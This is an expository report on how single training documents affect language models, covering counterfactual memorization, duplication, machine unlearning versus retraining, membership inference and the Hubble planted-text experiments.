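# What one training document adds to a language model: memorized text, widely attested facts, and what deletion can remove

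## Documents, facts and topics as things to remove

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words. It writes by repeatedly estimating how likely each possible continuation of a text is and choosing one. Developers train these models on very large collections of text, mostly web pages, along with academic papers, computer code and reference works. Some of that text later becomes a problem. A page may reveal where somebody lives, belong to a publisher who never agreed to its use, or explain how to break into a computer network. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, trace the hope of removing such material from a trained model to around 2016. Whether it can be removed depends a good deal on whether the target is a document, a fact or a whole subject.

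### How a model learns from text

Training begins by cutting text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual procedure. The model works through a document from the beginning and, at each position, gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that does come next. The penalty is close to zero if the model was confident in that token and large if it gave the token one chance in a thousand. The program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the penalty. The largest version of GPT-2, the early OpenAI model that Carlini and colleagues studied, has 1.5 billion weights.

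In principle, this procedure rewards memorizing, because a model would get the lowest possible penalty by storing which token follows every passage in the collection. With enough text, though, models mostly learn patterns that carry over to new documents. GPT-2's average penalty was only about 10% lower on its training pages than on pages that were not in its training data. This average can hide exceptions, and a few documents do have an individual effect on the model.

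Any single document is a tiny share of a language model's training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model whose developers published their training data, describes a main collection of 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents, or roughly 1,500 tokens per document on average.

No part of the finished model corresponds to one of those documents. Each document adjusts the same weights in turn, so several sources may have changed any given weight, which Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) call entanglement in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. Bogen and colleagues stress that an operator can't find and delete a document in a model the way they could a record in a database. Even checking whether a model's sentence occurs in its training data takes a separate tool. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built one for an earlier Olmo model. It searches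 an index of 3.2 billion documents, stored on 40 terabytes of disk, for word-for-word matches with the model's answer. They warn against reading a match as a cause. For example, a sentence about Dante might match ten pages even if none of them had much influence on it.

### An address and a birthplace

Two examples show the differences. One is a private person's home address that appears on one web page and nowhere else. The other is the fact that the poet Dante came from Florence, which appears in some form on thousands of pages.

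The address is a realistic worry. Carlini and colleagues generated text from GPT-2, picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorized, and found more than 600 of them word for word in the training data. One passage gave a real person's name, email address, phone number, fax number and physical address. Some of the strings they recovered appeared in just one training document. But GPT-2 was trained on even those strings more than once, because its training went over the whole collection about twelve times and a string could appear many times within one document.

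The Dante example comes from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022), which examines how a model's grasp of a fact relates to the number of training documents from which it could have learned that fact. This report calls that number the fact's support. The address has a support of one, while Dante's birthplace has a support in the thousands. The support of a passage of text is the number of training documents that contain it.

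You can count the documents that contain a passage by searching for its text. Facts are harder to count, since a page can give Dante's birthplace without the word "born" and can mention Dante and Florence while discussing his exile. Kandpal and colleagues approximated the number by counting documents that mention both names. When they checked 300 question-and-document pairs by hand, 33% of the documents held enough to answer the question and another 27% held something relevant. So a count of 5,000 probably overstates the number of pages that state the fact outright. It is still far higher than the count for the address, and for most purposes here the order of magnitude is enough.

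### One page, every copy, or all the support

Suppose the person with the address wants it removed. The developer can delete the page from the training collection, but if a directory site has copied the page, the address is still in the collection, and the developer has to find the copies too.

Raw web collections contain many copies of the same pages. The *Olmo 3* team started with 38.7 billion web documents and found that 67% were exact duplicates. Of the remainder, 23% were near-duplicates, such as one article under two site headers. Some of these copies exist because crawlers visit the same site repeatedly, so the figures overstate how often other people republish a page. The team removed the surplus copies before training, then deliberately repeated some high-quality documents. The number of copies of a page that a model trains on therefore depends on the developer's choices as well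 as on the web.

Removing everything that supports a fact is a much larger job. For Dante's birthplace, it would mean removing encyclopedia entries, travel guides, school essays and an unknown number of passing remarks. Few of these are even loose copies of each other, so deleting one encyclopedia entry and every copy of it would leave nearly all of them in place.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use a collection of shapes to illustrate the difference between removing particular training examples and removing the category they belong to. Suppose someone asks to remove two circles and one star. A model trained without those three items still handles circles correctly because many other circles remain, but it fails on the star because there were few stars to begin with. To remove circles altogether, the developer would have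 to find all of them. Triantafillou and colleagues propose using "untraining" for removing the effect of the listed items and reserving "unlearning" for removing the whole category. Most of the literature uses "unlearning" for both.

The two goals are the same when the listed items are the only examples of their kind. For example, while the address appears on only one page, deleting that page removes every copy of it and all the support for the address. For Dante, the two goals differ by thousands of documents.

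A whole topic is harder still to remove because nobody knows exactly where it ends. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, discuss an instruction to forget Stephen King, which could refer to his biography, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. Bogen and colleagues describe a similar problem with Spiderman. Deleting the copyrighted images leaves photographs of people in Halloween costumes, but deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colors red and blue removes far more than intended. For some abilities, there may be no sensible list of data to delete. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of detecting edges in images, which a model could learn from almost any picture.

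### Who asks for removal

Private individuals ask for removal because of what a model might disclose about them. OpenAI's help page *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains that, under some privacy laws, people may be able to have certain personal information kept out of ChatGPT's responses, for instance when it is inaccurate or no longer appropriate. Such a request concerns the chatbot's output, so the person need not know which training document contained the information, or whether any did.

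Rights holders can usually identify the text they want removed. Authors have sued OpenAI and Meta over their books, and Ghosal and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that requests the takedown of one investigative article on corporate pollution. The newspaper might want the model to stop reproducing the article's distinctive passages and to lose details that only this article reported, such as the names of whistleblowers inside the company, but to keep what it learned elsewhere about environmental regulation. This kind of demand to remove the effect of identified texts is a document-named request, and it has a fairly clear boundary.

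Safety teams start from a topic, such as hacking. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) links the decision to worries that more autonomous AI will make cyberattacks easier. Once the weights are public, anybody can run the model without the developer's filters, which is a strong reason to address the ability itself. The goal is to remove what the model knows or can do on the topic, whatever texts it came from, and deleting any single web page about hacking would hardly help.

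### Comparing models with and without a document

Researchers can measure what one document contributed by comparing models trained with it to models trained without it. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) train many models on random subsets of a collection, so that any given document is in some subsets and not others. They then measure how well each group of models predicts the document's text. The difference between the two groups' averages, which they call counterfactual memorization, is the document's effect on how well a model predicts that same document. They compare groups because training involves chance, so two individual models can differ for reasons unrelated to the document.

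A model that never had the page with the address has no good way to guess the house number, so the gap will be large if the other models learned it. For a plain sentence about Dante's birthplace there should be almost no gap, since both groups learned the fact from other pages. Researchers can also measure the gap on a different text from the one they left out, which gives the left-out document's counterfactual influence on that text. A page can show a large gap on its own text but have little influence on other texts. According to Triantafillou and colleagues, removing such a page makes the model worse at predicting that page and changes nothing else.

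Retraining applies this comparison to a removal request. The developer deletes the unwanted documents from the collection and trains a new model from scratch, so those documents cannot have affected its weights. Researchers often call this the "gold standard". Bogen and colleagues point out that it is expensive because the developer discards all the earlier training, and thousands of people may make requests, though the developer could handle these in batches. They keep the term in quotation marks because a retrained model can still produce what somebody wanted removed. It may generate a deleted phone number from general patterns in phone numbers, or infer something about a person's health from the records of similar people when a user supplies a few details. Similarly, a model retrained without one page on Dante can still state where he came from.

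Unlearning, in its original sense, tries to reach the same result by altering the existing model. The developer supplies a forget set, the texts whose effect should go, and a method adjusts the weights until the model resembles one trained without them. Since every training run comes out a little differently, the resemblance has to hold between two distributions of possible models. One common definition, which Triantafillou and colleagues reproduce, requires that for every set R of possible models

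Pr[retrained model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model is in R] + δ

and that the inequality also holds with the two models exchanged. The numbers ε and δ set the tolerance. If both are zero, unlearning and retraining yield exactly the same distribution, and small values allow a small discrepancy. Nothing in this definition demands that the model fail on the forget set. If the retrained model can still name Dante's birthplace, the unlearned one should name it too.

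Many methods called unlearning train the model to refuse certain questions, make certain answers less likely, or put a filter around the model. Yoon and colleagues object to the label, because a model that refuses every question about a subject scores well on tests that count wrong or missing answers, however little it resembles a retrained model. They report that rephrasing a question or training the model a little further often brings the supposedly forgotten material back. Their objection seems right for requests that name documents, where the retrained model is an obvious standard for comparison. It is weaker when someone only wants a chatbot to stop giving out an address, although even then a filter helps only as long as it catches every way of asking. Modern systems can also search the web and keep notes between sessions. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large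 Language Models*, conclude from a survey of the field that tests of the model alone cannot show that information has been removed from such a system.

The with-and-without comparison suggests that what a model learns from rare text depends on particular documents, while its learning of widely attested facts barely depends on any one document. If so, deleting the page with the address should work, and deleting a page about Dante should do next to nothing. There are two known complications. First, models often fail to learn rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that models do badly on questions with few relevant documents, so the address may never have entered the model, and deleting the page may remove nothing. Second, some text, such as a license notice or a syndicated news story, is copied across many sites. Zhang and colleagues observe that attempts to extract training text mostly turn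 up strings that occur often, yet leaving out one copy of such a string has little effect on the model's ability to predict it. A chatbot that reproduces a publisher's article in full could therefore still do so after being retrained without the copy from the publisher's own website.

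## Training 400 models to measure the effect of one document

Zhang and colleagues measured a document's effect by comparing models trained with it to models trained without it. Training a separate set of models for each document would have taken far too much computation, so they used the same 400 models to score every document in a collection.

### How the score works

Write x for a document, S for a random subset of the collection, A(S) for the model that comes out of training on S, and M(A(S), x) for how well that model predicts x. The counterfactual memorization of x is

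mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S]

where E is the average over random subsets and over the chance events of training. Zhang and colleagues measure performance by per-token accuracy. At each position the model sees the true text so far and picks the token it rates most likely to come next. It gets 1 for a correct pick and 0 for a wrong one, and the document's result is the average over all positions. A score of 0.3 therefore means that models trained on the document predict 30 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than models trained without it.

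They estimated this for three collections: RealNews (news articles), C4 (pages from a general web crawl) and Wiki40B:en (English Wikipedia). They cut each collection to its first 2^21 documents, about 2.1 million, and trained 400 models on each. Each model had about 112 million weights and trained on a random 25% of the documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of roughly 100 models and missing from that of the other 300, and its score compares these two groups.

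To check that 400 models were enough, they ranked the documents using fewer models and compared the rankings. With 192 models, the rank correlation with the ranking from all 400 was at least 0.992 for every collection. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on reducing the leakage of private training data, notes that even one pair of models trained on a random split of the data gives an unbiased estimate. But an estimate from a single pair is noisy, because it depends on the particular split and the two training runs.

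Zhang and colleagues trained each of the 400 models for 60 passes over its subset, far more than large models usually get, because the subsets were small. Accuracy on unseen text started to fall after about the fifth pass, a sign of overfitting. By the end, the RealNews models correctly predicted 47.59% of the tokens in their own training articles and 31.09% in articles held out for testing. This 16.5-point gap is roughly the average document's score.

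### Which documents scored high

The highest scores mostly went to odd-looking text. A press notice printed entirely in capital letters scored 0.65, and a page mixing English and Arabic and a recipe for pork soup with wonton noodles each scored 0.58. News reports of specific events, such as a story about a Texas student's suspension (0.28), tended to come next. Automated notices about stock options, which repeat the same sentences with a new company name and new prices, were near the bottom at about 0.04. Wikipedia has similar text in its many short articles stating that some place is an unincorporated community in Virginia.

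Scores were highest for documents of intermediate difficulty. Zhang and colleagues measured how easy a document is by adding the two groups' accuracies. Both groups did well on easy text, which left little room for a gap. On the hardest text, such as badly formatted pages, even the models that had trained on it 60 times did poorly. A low score can therefore mean either that the model learned the text from other pages or that it never learned it. Deleting the document changes little in either case, but in the first case the model retains content that might be a concern.

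Nearly every document had some effect. Of the RealNews articles, 99.5% scored above 0.1 at some point in training, but only 15% ever scored above 0.2.

### How copies lower the score

Among the roughly 38,000 RealNews articles with at least one near-duplicate, those with more near-duplicates tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.39).

Some arithmetic explains most of this. Suppose x has k exact duplicates elsewhere in the collection. Each model trains on a random 25% of the documents, so a model that lacks x also lacks all k duplicates with probability 0.75^k. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a model predicts 90% of the text's tokens if it trained on at least one copy and 30% if it trained on none. The models with x then average 0.9, and the models without x average 0.3 × 0.75^k + 0.9 × (1 − 0.75^k). The difference is mem(x) = 0.6 × 0.75^k.

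| Other copies (k) | Chance that a model without x has no copy at all | mem(x) in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 56% | 0.34 |
| 5 | 24% | 0.14 |
| 10 | 6% | 0.03 |

In every row, models trained on at least one copy of the text predict it equally well. The score falls only because the model depends less and less on this particular copy.

A real deletion would have even less effect than the table suggests. If a developer removes x from the full collection and retrains, all k duplicates remain, whereas a random subset may omit some. Under the same assumptions, the effect is therefore zero if even one duplicate exists, so random subsets overstate the effect of deleting a document with one or two duplicates. The assumption that one copy is enough is plausible after 60 passes, but less so after a single pass, when each further copy makes the text easier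 to extract.

### Influence on other texts

The same 400 models also give each document's counterfactual influence on a different text x′:

infl(x ⇒ x′) = E[M(A(S), x′) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x′) | x not in S]

Counterfactual memorization is the special case where x′ is x itself. For most held-out articles, Zhang and colleagues found that no single training article had an influence much above zero. The exceptions were mostly held-out articles that closely resembled an article in the training data.

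One of these was a news agency report from the Vatican about a book by the former pope Benedict XVI, which two websites carried in almost the same words. The copy in the training data had a memorization score of 0.1650 and an influence of 0.1209 on the held-out copy. About 73% of the benefit of training on one website's copy therefore carried over to the other's. For two differently worded reports of the same ice hockey game, the figures were 0.1439 and 0.0673, or 47%. For two reports of a turkey recall, they were 0.2094 and 0.0360, or 17%, because the training article listed package sizes and product codes that the held-out one left out. These pairs were hand-picked, but it makes sense that training on one article helps less with another when they share less wording.

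Above a memorization score of about 0.4, a document's largest influence on any held-out article dropped sharply. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many documents above that score are low-quality text, which a model can only memorize and which contains little that would help with anything else.

### Why a model may need to memorize rare examples

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) presents a theoretical argument which suggests that training a model not to memorize such text would have a downside, even if memorizing it seems useless. The paper is also the source of the definition that Zhang and colleagues adapted. Feldman studied classifiers, programs that assign labels to items, such as the name of the bird in a photograph. A classifier has memorized an example's label if it gets the label right after training on data that includes the example, but would probably get it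 wrong after training on the same data without it.

Feldman starts from the observation that data fall into many small groups, such as photographs of one species among leaves. A few groups are common and a great many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. In a dataset of n examples, some groups will therefore appear exactly once. Such an example, called a singleton, may come from a group that makes up about 1/n of all data. New examples from that group will occasionally appear, so memorizing the label helps. Or the singleton may come from a group so rare that another example will almost certainly never appear, and memorizing the label doesn't help. One example isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. Groups with a frequency around 1/n can together make up a sizable share of new data, so a classifier that ignores singletons loses accuracy. To avoid the loss, it has to memorize the labels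 of all singletons, including those that don't help.

The formal result is a lower bound on a learning method's error:

error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons it gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a group, given that it appeared exactly once in the dataset. Feldman works this out for 50,000 groups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 training examples, about 17% are singletons, and each one the method gets wrong adds about 0.47/n to its error. A method that fits none of them does about 7 percentage points worse than the best possible method, whose error is about 15% when there are ten equally common labels.

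A private person's address on a single web page seems to be the useless kind of singleton, because knowing the house number helps to predict almost nothing else. But during training it resembles a page that introduces an obscure town, which may well come up again. If the argument carries over to language models, memorizing some private details is a by-product of learning about rare subjects. By the same argument, when a group has many examples, there is no need to memorize any one of them, because the others supply the label. A page giving Dante's birthplace belongs to such a group.

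There is some evidence from image classification that limiting how much any one training example can change a model makes it less accurate. Feldman cites classifiers trained with differential privacy, which guarantees such a limit. On photographs of house numbers, one such classifier was 82.7% accurate, compared to 92.8% for the same model without the guarantee.

It is less clear whether the theory fits language models. It concerns labels, whereas a language model makes a long series of predictions for each page of text, many of them easy to make from general knowledge of the language. The bound is also weak if few groups have a frequency near 1/n. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes a later proof that accurate learning requires memorizing singletons, but expresses doubt about how far the assumptions behind such results hold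 for typical datasets.

### Low scores for text that a model can partly reproduce

The arithmetic about copies implies that a text could have a low score even though the model reproduces it easily. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*. They further trained GPT-Neo, an openly available model with 1.3 billion weights, on questions and their answers. Their dataset had 1,000 unique records, plus five versions each of another 100 records, made up of the original and four copies, each with one answer token replaced by a random one. They trained 1,000 models, each on a random half of the 1,500 records, and computed the influence of every record on every other.

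Meeus and colleagues measured influence as a reduction in the model's penalty, or loss, instead of a gain in accuracy. A record's influence on itself averaged 1.410 for unique records and 0.495, about a third as much, for records with near-duplicates. Yet when the models were given only the question, their answers were much closer to the training text for the records with near-duplicates. These answers had an average BLEU score, a measure of overlapping word sequences that runs from 0 to 1, of 0.363, compared with 0.070 for the unique records.

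Meeus and colleagues describe the duplicated records as "(near-)extractable", which slightly overstates an average of 0.363. Results varied widely between records, and the models must have reproduced many answers only in part. Still, a ranking by memorization score would put the duplicated records below the unique ones, even though the duplicated records are more likely to leak.

The score fell to 35% of its usual value. If any one version were enough to teach the answer, the earlier arithmetic would apply with a probability of 0.5 in place of 0.75. A model without the original would lack the other four versions only 0.5^4 of the time, so the score should have fallen to about 6%. Therefore an altered copy is an imperfect substitute for the original, or extra copies keep helping after the first, or both.

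Meeus and colleagues propose looking at the whole list of influences on a text. For unique records, the largest influence was on average 9.1 times the second largest. For records with near-duplicates, the ratio was only 1.3, because several versions shared the influence. They tried the same ratio on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, where they hadn't planted any copies. Among images with above-average self-influence, the one with the lowest ratio had an influence of 0.6680 on itself, and a near-duplicate had an influence of 0.6681 on it. A developer handling a deletion request could treat a low ratio as a sign that other copies probably need to be deleted too.

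### Does the score exaggerate memorization?

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* that the with-and-without gap overstates memorization. A model that never trains on a text first gets better at predicting it, as it learns the language in general, and later gets worse, as it overfits to other texts. Counterfactual memorization compares the models trained with and without the text at the same point in training, so any such decline widens the gap.

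Suppose the loss on x of the model trained without x falls to 1.0 at the fifth pass and rises to 1.5 by the last, while the model trained with x ends at 0.5. The final gap is 1.0, but half of it arises because the model without x got worse after the fifth pass. Ghosh and colleagues would instead compare 0.5 with 1.0, the lowest loss of the model without x. They call this difference contextual memorization and prove that it never exceeds the counterfactual score.

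The objection applies to the 400-model experiment, where accuracy on unseen text peaked around the fifth pass but training continued to the sixtieth. Those scores probably partly reflect a decline in the models trained without the document. The stricter measure seems better for studying rote learning but worse for studying deletion. A developer who retrains a model after deleting a document would normally use the same number of passes as before, and the retrained model would have any flaws that result.

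Using Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, and strings generated from artificial grammars, Ghosh and colleagues also found that frequent and infrequent strings were about equally prone to counterfactual memorization. This does not contradict Zhang and colleagues, because the two experiments remove different things. The grammar experiments measure dependence on all copies of a string together, since the comparison model is trained without any of them. The −0.39 from the experiment with 400 models describes dependence on a single page, since one copy is left out and the others are included or excluded by chance. If a text is frequent, removing one copy may have almost no effect even when removing all of them would have a large one.

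These experiments also partly support Feldman's conclusion outside classification. By the time the models predicted new strings best, they had memorized some of their training strings, and in the less predictable languages they had memorized nearly all of them.

The paper's first version, *Rethinking Memorization Measures and their Implications in Large Language Models* (2025), criticizes a different approach, which counts any training text that a model can reproduce as memorized. It examines 10,000 strings that a Pythia model with a billion weights had reproduced from its training data. An OLMo model of similar size, trained on a different collection, predicted 52.39% of them with at least 90% accuracy. Many were runs of consecutive dates, numbered lists or software licenses. Some of these, especially the licenses, may have been in both collections, so the figure doesn't prove that half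 of the strings are predictable from context alone. But it is a good reason to check whether a model could predict a text without training on it before concluding that the model memorized it.

### Larger models and fewer passes

The models in the original experiment were tiny by current standards, and 60 passes is an extreme amount of repetition. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger version of the with-and-without comparison in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained over 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion weights, each on up to 50 million C4 documents. Their aim was membership inference, which means working out whether a text was in a model's training data. For each text, they compared the loss of the model under attack with the losses of 128 reference models, some trained with the text and some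 without.

They report success as the probability that the attack ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so guessing would score 0.5. For models trained for one pass on an amount of data suited to their size, the score was between 0.547 and 0.699. In a separate run with a 140-million-weight model, it rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. A document evidently leaves a much fainter trace after one pass than after many, so the scores from 60 passes shouldn't be read as estimates for a typical large model.

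A document could have a detectable effect on the model and still be practically impossible to extract. Of the 1,000 documents that the attack most confidently identified as training data, 713 were. Even for the easiest of these to extract, an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the next 50 tokens. Meeus and colleagues had found the opposite case, in which texts with low scores were partly extractable.

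The final version of the study, *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), adds that many verdicts on whether a particular text was in the training data vary so much between training runs that they are no better than coin flips. This matters for removal requests, which usually concern one particular model. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* that the original score is an average over many models, so it describes what a type of model tends to memorize.

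Lesci and colleagues used a method from economics to study specific models without retraining them. The models came from the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion weights and whose developers published the training data and snapshots from during training. The researchers compared how much a model's predictions improved on a group of texts after training on them with how much they improved on held-out texts over the same period. If predictions improved by 5 units on the first set and 3 on the second, the effect of training on that group would be 2 units, assuming that the two sets would otherwise have improved equally.

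They found that larger models memorized more and kept it for longer, and they detected no lasting effect in the smallest model. The effects of many groups of texts faded below detection by the end of the first pass, and texts from the final stretch of training left the strongest traces. Hayes and colleagues also found that later texts were easier to identify. How much a page matters may therefore depend partly on when the model trained on it. But the Pythia estimates are averages over large groups of texts, so a group with no visible average effect could still contain a strongly memorized page.

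For still larger models, researchers mostly estimate influence from gradients, which describe how a small change to each weight would alter the loss. *LoRIF* (2026) applies such a method to a 70-billion-weight model and 3.8 million training examples. Preparing the data took about 190 hours on a powerful machine. Retraining to check the estimates was practical only for a small GPT-2 model, where the best version's predictions had a correlation of about 0.39 with the real outcomes. That may be good enough to find documents worth examining, but not to guarantee that deleting one of them will have a given effect.

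### Wording and facts

Per-token accuracy also gives every token the same weight, and the part of a page that someone wants removed may be short. If an address takes up 10 tokens of a 1,000-token page, learning it perfectly can add at most 0.01 to the page's score. Zhang and colleagues could see no relationship between documents whose influence was below 0.02. So a page could have an unremarkable score and still be the model's only source for the address. A researcher could avoid this by scoring only those 10 tokens.

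Facts also raise the problem of paraphrase, since many pages can state the same fact in different words. Zhang and colleagues mostly found strong influence between texts that overlapped heavily, but suspected that more capable models would also show it between texts that share only their meaning. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues examined this case with invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value. They taught these facts to Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion weights, using between 1 and 50 differently worded documents per fact. Then they tested whether gradient-based methods could identify the documents responsible for a correct answer.

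A method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when there was one document per fact, but with 50 per fact, fewer than 10% of the documents it ranked highest were correct. A second method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%, and most others did badly throughout. Keyword search did well, partly because the invented functions had unusual names.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to how the methods score a document. Only a few tokens in it state the fact, and averaging over the whole text dilutes their effect. The usual loss makes this worse because its gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the correct token. Once the model has learned the fact well, p is close to 1, so these tokens add almost nothing to the score. Removing that factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage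 points.

The test counts any document that states the fact as correct, so a perfect result would identify documents that support the fact, but it would not show that the model depends on any one of them. With 50 such documents in the training data, leaving out the top-ranked one would probably change the model's answer very little.

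## Repeated text in the Hubble models

Models reproduce text that has many copies in their training data far more readily than text with a single copy, though each of the many copies contributes little. The number of copies needed for a model to reproduce a text matters to anyone who hopes to prevent this by deleting pages. The most direct evidence comes from Hubble, a family of openly published models whose developers planted texts in the training data and controlled the number of copies of each text. Earlier studies relied on text that already had many copies on the web.

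### Early work on deduplication

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence about wedding design 61,036 times in C4, even though C4's creators had already tried to remove repeated paragraphs. They used two methods to find repeats. The first sorts every position in the collection alphabetically by the text that follows it, which places repeated passages next to each other, and then removes the surplus copies of any passage of at least 50 tokens. It cut 7.18% of C4's tokens. The second compares the five-token sequences in two documents and flags pairs with a large overlap. It marked 3.04% of C4's documents as near-duplicates.

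Lee and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 billion weights on the original collection and on each cleaned version. They generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt and measured the share of tokens that belonged to a 50-token run copied exactly from the training data. After one pass over the data, the share was 1.93% for the original collection and 0.19% and 0.14% for the cleaned versions. Even the models trained on cleaned data reproduced a text more often if the original collection contained duplicates of it.

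The rate at which a model reproduces a training sequence rises faster than the number of copies in the training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated large amounts of text from several models and counted how often each training sequence appeared. On average, a sequence with ten copies appeared about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one copy. They also drew a million samples from each of two models from Lee and colleagues. The model trained on the original C4 produced 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences from its training data, and the model trained on deduplicated data produced 68,090, about a twentieth as many.

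Models still copy some text that occurs only once in their training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examines the longest copied passage in each output and counts how often its first 50 tokens occur in the training data. When the open model Comma wrote without a prompt, 40% of these openings occurred at least 100 times and 18% occurred only once. This is compatible with the earlier result because unique text is so much more plentiful than repeated text that it can make up nearly a fifth of the copied passages, even if any particular unique text is very unlikely to appear.

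*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contain a k-token string p directly followed by s, and the model outputs s when given p and always choosing its most likely next token. In the paper's tests, s was the last 50 tokens of a longer sequence. The tests mainly used the GPT-Neo family, whose largest model has six billion weights.

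The share of extractable sequences rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 to 100 copies adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Making the model ten times larger added 19 percentage points. Longer prompts also increased the share. For the largest model, 33% of the test sequences were extractable with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450. These percentages come from a sample with far more repeated text than an ordinary training collection, so they are useful for comparing conditions but a poor guide to how much of the whole collection is extractable.

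Carlini and colleagues also tested the models from the deduplication experiment. For sequences with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, removing exact repeats lowered the extractable share from 3.6% to 1.2%. The benefit continued up to about 100 copies and then disappeared. Sequences with at least 408 copies were more extractable than any less frequent group, even after deduplication. They suggest this is probably because deduplication misses some copies, since reasonable definitions of a duplicate differ. A search that finds 99% of a text's 5,000 copies leaves 50 in place.

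Text with many copies on the web also tends to differ from other text. Carlini and colleagues found that T5 models memorized sequences with 138 to 158 copies more often than sequences with 159 to 196. Most sequences in the first group were largely blank space, which is easy to predict. In web text, the relationship between copy count and memorization therefore reflects both repetition and the kinds of text that people and computer programs repeat.

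### How Hubble separates repetition from content

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem by choosing at random how many copies of each text to plant in the training data. They trained models with about one billion (1B) or eight billion (8B) weights on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of English web text. For each of the four combinations, they trained a standard model on the web text alone and a perturbed model on the same web text with the planted texts added.

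The planted material included:

- passages from Wikipedia and from popular and obscure books
- sentences that have a differently worded twin, which stayed out of the training data
- biographies of invented people, real court records and chat logs
- questions with their answers from standard tests of language models.

Wei and colleagues assigned each text to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, with fewer levels for the smaller sets. They inserted each copy as a separate document between two ordinary ones. To keep the counts close to exact, they first deleted 7,540 web documents that matched planted texts and dropped short test items that already appeared in the web text. The copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller collection.

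With this design, researchers can estimate the average effect of a deletion without retraining. They can compare texts with 16 copies to texts with none to estimate the effect of deleting all 16, or to texts with four copies to estimate the effect of deleting 12. Thousands of planted texts in the same model might affect one another. To check this, Wei and colleagues trained three 1B models, each with only one kind of planted text (copyright, privacy or test material), and these behaved like the model that had everything.

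### Model size and collection size

A simple way to look for traces of a text is to measure the model's loss on it. The table gives the probability that a text with the stated number of copies has a lower loss than a text with none, for models trained on 500 billion tokens. Guessing would give 0.5. The passages come from obscure books.

| Copies | Book passages, 1B | Book passages, 8B | Biographies, 1B | Biographies, 8B |
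|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.538 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.556 | 0.557 | 0.652 |
| 16 | 0.552 | 0.732 | 0.696 | 0.897 |
| 64 | 0.730 | 0.996 | 0.928 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The smaller model needed 64 copies of the book passages to reach the level of memorization that the larger one reached with 16. In Wei and colleagues' other tests, the larger model also showed stronger memorization at the same number of copies.

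A single copy had almost no effect by this measure. The score of 0.539 overstates the effect, because the standard 8B model, which trained on none of these passages, scored 0.522 on the same comparison. The passages that got one copy happened to be slightly easier to predict even without training on them.

On nearly all tasks, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies in the larger of the two training collections. Both 8B perturbed models trained on the same planted texts, but a text planted 16 times appeared about once every 6 billion tokens in the smaller collection and once every 31 billion in the larger. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and recommend it as a way to reduce the risk from sensitive text.

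The advice works best for text whose number of copies stays fixed as the collection grows. For example, if a private person's address is on one web page, crawling five times as much of the web won't usually turn up four more copies. But a larger crawl will probably contain more copies of a software license or a syndicated news story, so the frequency of that text may not fall at all.

### Early and late copies

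In six more 1B models, each trained on 100 billion tokens, the planted texts appeared during only one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized the texts. When they all came in the last quarter, it memorized more than the ordinary perturbed model, whose copies were spread over all of training.

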